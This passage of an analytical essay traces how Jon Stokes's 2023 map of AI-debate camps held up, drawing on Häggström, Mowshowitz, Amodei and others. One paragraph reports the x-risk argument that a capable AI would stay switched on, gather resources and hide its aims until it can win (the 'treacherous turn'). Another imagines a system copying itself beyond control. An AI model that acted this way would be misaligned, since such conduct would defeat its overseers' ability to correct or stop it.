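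Stokes's forecast that the Deniers' allies would desert them for the language police has done badly. The Deniers instead gained allies among the artists and anti-capitalists whom he had classed as blue-tribe Boomers. Justen describes how the researchers on ethics and bias merged into a larger left-leaning coalition, which he calls "Bluesky AI", that largely opposes AI in its present form. Its members still object to biased systems and badly paid data work, and have added concerns about water and energy use, copyright, and harm to critical thinking.

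He was wrong because most of these complaints do not depend on the models performing badly. A better model may use more electricity, and an illustrator has more to fear from a program that draws well. Progress has weakened only the claim that the technology is a fraud.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have kept making that claim. They wrote, in a phrase quoted by Religion News Service, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", meaning that many who warn of extinction are advertising their own products or seeking money for their research. In September 2026, on CECE's podcast episode *Stop Worrying About AI Doomsday. Worry About This* (2026), Hanna was still telling people to worry about hidden labour and centralised power rather than doomsday. Stokes correctly predicted that this clique would not ally with the x-riskers, but that counts against his larger forecast, which needed the two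 groups to be on the same side.

### Accelerationists in government

Stokes expected accelerationists to be outnumbered, and they probably are, but he did not foresee how much power they would gain. By Justen's account, fewer people call themselves e/acc than in 2024, but what he calls the Tech Right, led by Sacks and Andreessen, has adopted their hostility to regulation. After losing twice in Congress, the Tech Right got an executive order from President Trump in December 2025. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. Bannon denounced the order, but neither AI safety nor Bluesky AI had anyone in the White House to argue against it.

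The merger has changed what the accelerationists stand for. Early e/acc had a theory about intelligence spreading through the universe, and its founder looked forward to minds that were no longer biological, whereas the Tech Right talks about American supremacy. A Republican official who wants to beat China sides with the Tech Right without believing any of the older doctrine, so the prediction that "everyone else becomes e/acc" holds only if "e/acc" means opposing regulation.

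### People who want neither a halt nor full speed

A computer-made map of the debate casts more doubt on Stokes's forecast of two sides. The two researchers who compared the social networks also picked about 50 Twitter accounts for the quality of their discussion of AI, then found similar accounts by looking at who follows whom. They left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. They collected 400,000 tweets posted after 1 March 2023 from about 740 of the most influential accounts, had an AI model summarise each person's views, and grouped the summaries into five clusters.

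| Cluster | Main belief | Side in Stokes's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | Catastrophe is possible, but good institutions and engineering can prevent it while work continues | Neither |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so the world needs a moratorium now | Butlerian |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Larger models will reach general intelligence, and developers can solve safety along the way | Accelerationist |
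| Open Source Democratizers | A few closed companies are the main danger, so models should be open | Mostly accelerationist |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models will not reach general intelligence, and present harms matter more | Butlerian |

The exact number of clusters doesn't mean much, because the researchers chose the first accounts by hand and relied on AI summaries. Slightly different choices might have produced four groups or seven. Their sample also favours people who discuss AI seriously, so it has few of Stokes's Boomers. The first cluster is still a problem for Stokes, because its members both believe in catastrophic risk and want to keep building.

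Anthropic is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but also argued that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He wants Anthropic at the front because good practices spread faster from a leading company, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the field.

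Amodei's company, Anthropic, had just delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on stronger ones. Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

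Both of Stokes's sides reject this position. Sacks had already attacked Amodei in August over regulation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. (The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers.) Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China over a slowdown lasting many years.

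Stokes could reply that Anthropic is really an accelerationist company with misgivings, since six weeks is trivial beside the many years Lifland wants. The accelerationist side would then include a company that asks Congress for speed limits, and Sacks would be fighting an ally. Others in the industry share Amodei's position. More than 1,100 people signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", which circulated among staff at the leading laboratories. The AI Daily Brief lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among them. The signatories, most of whom presumably kept working on AI, complained that the world lacks the tools to pace it deliberately.

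### Where open-source developers belong

The 2023 essay has no camp for people who publish models for anyone to download and change, which is strange because Stokes was one of their champions. In *Regulating AI won't protect Americans; it's about Big Tech having a monopoly*, published in The Blaze, he argued that a model able to answer most everyday questions might fit into about three gigabytes, the size of a large mobile game. People could then run it themselves and ignore Google and Microsoft. He feared that app stores and cloud companies would treat these models as contraband, citing copyright, hate speech, disinformation or fake pornography.

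The enemies he named there included indie artists and Google's critics, who would be Butlerians on his map, but also Google itself. Google would prefer that people use AI on its servers rather than stop it. Stokes therefore also needs to ask who controls the models, a question that his choice between Butlerians and accelerationists leaves out.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against controlling AI development in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He said a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. In his view, the only way to rule out misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service, which gives whoever retains full access power over everyone else. Howard therefore wanted governments to regulate what people do with models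 and leave their development alone. The weakness is that nobody can recall a published model, so a rule about use has to catch every dangerous user after the fact.

Accelerationists welcome that conclusion, and Justen counts the protection of open-source work among their stated concerns. The reasons differ, though. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) to speed up only technologies that help people defend themselves and those that spread power instead of concentrating it. His proposal is close to Stokes's remedy for accidents, but Buterin could consistently oppose a faster and more powerful closed model that Andreessen would welcome. Hanna, whom Stokes would surely have called an Intelligence Denier, also recommends distributed technology to strengthen communities.

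Most open-source developers would vote with the accelerationists on a bill to license the training of large models, but many of them might vote with Hanna on a bill to break up the largest AI companies.

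## How the map was received and how Stokes's position changed

Few people responded to Stokes's essay in public, and those who did mostly liked it. Chapman (2023) recommended it on Twitter the day it came out, calling it an "excellent survey of positions, and the tribes-in-formation adopting them". His is the only easily traceable reply from anyone on the map, though Marcus, Bender, Gebru and Yudkowsky may also have responded somewhere. Chapman's praise carries some weight because he disagreed with Stokes about slowing AI down. But he belonged to Stokes's own camp, which the essay treats more kindly than any other, so a Denier's opinion would have been a harder test of the map.

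Another reader found the essay fun and worth reading but disagreed with half of it, without specifying which parts. TrendMacro, an investment research firm, linked to *AI Safety* on its website without comment. The newsletter's audience was small. In September 2025, the ten latest posts on Stokes's home page had between 14 and 40 likes each.

Chapman also told his followers they could get the essence of the essay from Stokes's Twitter thread about it. In the thread, Stokes wrote that he expected the Butlerian turn sooner rather than later, which is the closest he came to giving a date for his forecast.

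In the comments under the essay, one reader compared Yudkowsky's alarm to the panics over nuclear power and Covid. Another, who saw no conflict between fearing accidents and fearing extinction, found that Stokes's account of tribes helped make sense of an argument on another newsletter. The commenter's opponents there had worries about near-term AI that seemed reasonable, but they treated anyone with longer-term worries as "beneath contempt". When the commenter pointed out how political this was, they denied it and added that the other side had started it.

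### The correction about x-riskers

At 11:30 a.m. on the day of publication, Stokes added a note to *AI Safety*. He accepted the objection that "certain, instant doom" was an extreme position, though a prominent one. He wrote that many people who call themselves x-riskers think only that doom is a significant possibility, large enough to make stopping or slowing AGI worthwhile. He left the original definition above the note, with Yudkowsky as its example, and did not take back the phrase "sci-fi nonsense".

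The note undermines the map more than Stokes acknowledged. In the first version, x-riskers were certain of doom and Chernobylists dismissed it, so nobody could belong to both camps. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can also expect medical chatbots to kill patients. Such a person is closer to Chapman on policy than Stokes is.

The commenter's figure of at least a million Chernobyls for an extinction is reasonable. A group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 people would eventually die from Chernobyl's radiation, and the death of all eight billion people alive would be two million times as many deaths. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction would therefore equal, on average, 200 Chernobyls. But the same calculation could be made for any imaginable catastrophe, so x-riskers still need a reason to think AI extinction is at least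 that likely. They have offered reasons, which Stokes did not answer.

Stokes could have drawn a better boundary by asking how much warning people will get. Suppose an AI system that orders drugs for a hospital makes a fatal mistake, and the staff turn it off. A second system mismanages a power grid, and engineers need two days to regain control. A third copies itself to other computers before anyone can stop it. An engineer would look for similar faults in all three, such as poor testing, too much access and no reliable off switch. A Chernobylist can hope that the first accident will teach people to prevent the third.

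Many x-riskers doubt that it will. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets out their reasons in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and most goals have nothing to do with human welfare. Whatever its goal, a capable system would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. It would also have reason to hide its aims and abilities until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". If that is right, a long run of harmless behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and the worst failure may be the first one anybody sees. People can accept this argument without being certain of doom, so whether they accept it separates the camps more clearly than Stokes's first definition did.

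### Regulation, then silence

The note about x-riskers explicitly changed the map. In his later essays, Stokes describes changes in his own opinions and interests, and none of the titles indicates a new version of the camps.

On 22 June 2023 Stokes published an essay on what the rules for AI should be. At the start of the extract that appeared as RealClearBooks' *How To Regulate AI, If You Must*, he says he is certain that governments will regulate AI and that their first attempt will do more harm than good. He thought AI was too powerful to escape regulation and so new that legislators would be "fighting the last war". He disliked most of the people writing the rules and expected poor results from them. But he saw a rare opportunity, because those building AI and writing about it could set the terms of a debate that would last for generations.

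In March, Stokes had told readers that they would end up as either Butlerians or accelerationists, but by June he was an accelerationist with advice for regulators. This wasn't quite a reversal, because he had opposed the pause letter on the grounds that its central demand made no sense, which left room for rules that did. It also fits his belief that his side was outnumbered, since someone who expects to lose the argument over whether to regulate has good reason to join the argument over how to do it. Still, his own position was an early sign that the debate had more than two sides.

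Eight days later Stokes published a guest post arguing that governments should reduce the risks of AI by speeding up the production of knowledge. Its subtitle limited the subject to "non-existential" risks, the kind that worried Chernobylists.

The home page of Stokes's newsletter then lists no posts for 21 months, from 30 June 2023 to 5 April 2025, though he may have written elsewhere or removed posts. During that time, the European Union adopted its AI Act, President Biden issued his executive order on AI, and an election brought accelerationists into the White House. These events were the first real tests of Stokes's forecast.

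### Agnosticism in 2025

When Stokes returned, he wrote mainly as a user of AI. Two posts in April 2025 explained how to do "real work" with language models, and others covered the history of reasoning models and recent research on their limits. In June he described spending many hundreds of dollars on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and blamed himself when it stopped working well for him. He also defended Cluely, a start-up that had advertised its AI assistant as a way to cheat, arguing that cheating is sometimes good.

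That same month he and Julie Fredrickson spoke at the Doomer Optimism Campout in Story, Wyoming. "Doomer" has a different meaning here. Doomer optimists expect industrial society to decline and look for good ways to live through it, often on farms or in small communities. Stokes described the audience as farmers, academics, dissidents and quite a few "Uncle Ted fans", admirers of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a campaign against industrial technology. He and Fredrickson wanted to offer "whitepills", internet slang for reasons to be hopeful. The organisers advised against notes and slides, so the pair improvised, and in July they published a heavily edited version as "Be Not Afraid: Gods, Monsters, and Generative AI".

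The venue is better evidence of Stokes's position than the title. The Blaze's *How a rustic retreat below the Bighorn Mountains* lists him as a speaker at a doomer optimism event in Wyoming alongside the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a well-known critic of what he calls "the Machine". Stokes's 2023 map would have placed most of this crowd among the Butlerians with metaphysical objections. He wrote then as though people only needed to learn the two sides and pick one. Two years later he was travelling to Wyoming to reassure the other side in person, which would make little sense if he thought everyone's place was fixed.

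"Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI" followed on 15 September. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI far beyond human ability.) In the opening lines, as given in Reletter's *jonstokes.com*, Stokes says people often ask whether he believes either is imminent. He always answers that he is "extremely skeptical", but admits that this answer is partly "tribal". His considered view was that nobody, himself included, knows whether such systems are possible or when they might arrive. About seven months later, the essay was still the newest in Reletter's listing.

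In 2023 Stokes had explained other people's opinions of AI by their loyalties, and he had described his own loyalties too. But here he applied the explanation to his own stated belief about the technology. His candid admission that this belief had shown which side he was on supports his original theory.

His view of AGI had also changed. The postscript to the 2023 essay suggested that GPT-5 might "possibly rocket" into a regime that looked much more like superhuman AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it made no such leap. Five weeks later Stokes was describing himself as agnostic and, in company, as a sceptic. The timing suggests that GPT-5 influenced him, though he may have changed his mind well before its release.

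Agnosticism is also awkward for a Chernobylist who calls extinction "sci-fi nonsense". If nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, nobody can rule out the danger from it. The moderate x-riskers whom Stokes recognised in his note need only a significant possibility of that danger to make their case. Stokes could still say the possibility is too vague to act on, which is a more modest claim than the one he made in 2023.

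### Hostility between ethics and safety

Most people describe the debate with fewer groups than Stokes used. The most familiar version, in which one side worries about present harms and the other about extinction, is largely a caricature. Many researchers work on both, and a company that cannot stop its chatbot from producing racial slurs will probably struggle to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. *What Is AI Safety?* therefore recommends judging each effort to prevent harm on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm.

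Stokes's map has the same fault insofar as it gives each person one main fear. But it mostly describes people's public loyalties, which a list of shared problems leaves out. These loyalties are more clear-cut than people's opinions, which lie on a spectrum. On a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security, Kevin Frazier observed that a person might be 30 percent ethicist and 70 percent doomer, yet many people on X put "doomer" or "e/acc" in their profiles.

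Häggström, whose own sympathies are with AI safety, asks why the two communities are so hostile when both want AI to benefit people. The usual complaint is that the public has a fixed amount of interest in the consequences of AI, so every headline about extinction draws attention away from bias and privacy. But such headlines might also make people more interested in the whole subject, which would help the ethicists. The two preliminary studies he cites support this. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after the open letters of spring 2023. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first encountered safety concerns became more willing to support work on ethical problems.

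Grunewald's result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI that year. Friedrich's experiment avoids that problem, and it suggests that ordinary people do not see the two worries as rivals and that the hostility is mainly among professionals. Stokes expected the truce between the language police and the x-riskers to be temporary, but if the public cares about both worries, politicians have a reason to keep the two causes together even if the leaders of those causes can't stand each other.

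Häggström also found the quarrel lopsided. He had expected both communities to tell each other to be quiet, but nearly all the demands he found came from ethicists. He suggests that some ethicists began by mocking science fiction to sound sensible and eventually came to believe the mockery. Those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may also struggle to grasp a danger that would kill everyone alike. He admits that these explanations are speculative. A simpler one is that the safety side had less to complain about because it had a wealthy backer in Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as Justen notes.

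Häggström's criticism of Gebru and Torres is more concrete than that of Stokes, who complained about their theory of eugenics without examining it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, then added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström pointed out that Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison without the addition, which made Hinton, an opponent of theirs, look more callous than he was.

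### Three possible alliances

Stokes expected the camps to merge into two. Häggström starts with ethics, safety and accelerationism and shows that any two of them can unite against the third. At the public Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued that AI posed no existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it did. The pairs might well have been different if the motion had been about regulating AI companies.

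Häggström wants the ethics and safety camps to unite against the accelerationists. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the case two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Alexander wrote that people who wanted less racist chatbots and people afraid of "murderbots" faced the same difficulty, because the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs.

Torres sees a third alliance, in which the safety and accelerationist camps side against the ethics camp. Both movements grew out of the same hopes for technology, so on this view safety advocates will rejoin the race to build advanced AI as soon as they believe they know how to control it. Häggström once found this absurd, but came to think it had some merit. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies kept competing to build more advanced systems.

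Häggström's account is a better guide to alliances than Stokes's forecast because it makes them depend on the question at issue, but it describes people much more coarsely. Häggström assigns AI takeover to safety, and bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use to ethics, which leaves no obvious place for the fear that a hospital chatbot will kill patients by mistake. Stokes has a camp for people with that fear. He also noticed that Marcus and Bender, both ethicists by Häggström's definition, were feuding on Twitter, and he included people who bring their old political loyalties to the argument but have no theory of AI.

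### Sorting people by what they expect AI to do

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks that sincere disagreements about AI usually come down to what people expect it to be able to do. In *The Three AI Pills*, published in August 2026, he arranges those expectations as a ladder, with a "pill" for each step:

| Pills taken | Belief | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is close to useless | Unreasonable |
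| AI | AI can do what it already does, but will not improve much | Unreasonable |
| AI and AGI | AI will do far more, but daily life will stay recognisable | Reasonable, though he thinks it wrong |
| AI, AGI and ASI | AI will do nearly everything better than people within our lifetimes | His own view |

The ladder explains why Stokes could not have told effective altruists from accelerationists at a party, which had puzzled him. Many members of both groups are on the top step. They expect the same extraordinary machines but disagree about whether these will kill everyone. Most of the public has never reached the first step.

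Mowshowitz also thinks the second pill is enough to justify nearly every policy under serious discussion, including safety testing, disclosure rules and more research on alignment. Only more burdensome measures, such as an international pause, depend on the third. People who disagree about superintelligence could therefore support the same bill without becoming Butlerians, a possibility that Stokes's two sides don't allow for.

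Both writers accuse people of denying intelligence, but they mean different things. Stokes's Intelligence Deniers reject the idea that intelligence can be measured and ranked. Mowshowitz uses "Intelligence Denialism" for the belief that being smarter stops mattering much beyond roughly the level of a clever human. An economist who trusts IQ tests completely could be a denialist in Mowshowitz's sense. One of his readers defended the denialist view by comparing intelligence to the roundness of a wheel, which can always increase, though after a while nobody can feel the difference. The comparison is good, but a wheel has only one job, and a mind that can no longer improve at one task can move on to another.

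The ladder works badly for people whose objections don't depend on what AI can do. Gebru's complaints about exploited workers and concentrated power would apply at every step. The ladder also has no step that neatly fits the view of another of Mowshowitz's readers, who expected superhuman performance in mathematics and coding, where machines can generate their own training data, but slow progress almost everywhere else.

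Stokes is hard to place as well. He had plainly taken the first pill by 2025, given what he was spending on Claude Code. His agnosticism about AGI does not show that he refused the second, because Mowshowitz uses "AGI" to mean something much weaker than a machine that can do any mental work a person can. Mowshowitz asks people who stop at the second pill to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do, so that events can prove them wrong. That would be a good test of a sincere forecast, but it would be less useful for the answer Stokes had been giving about AGI, which was partly a way of saying whose side he was on.
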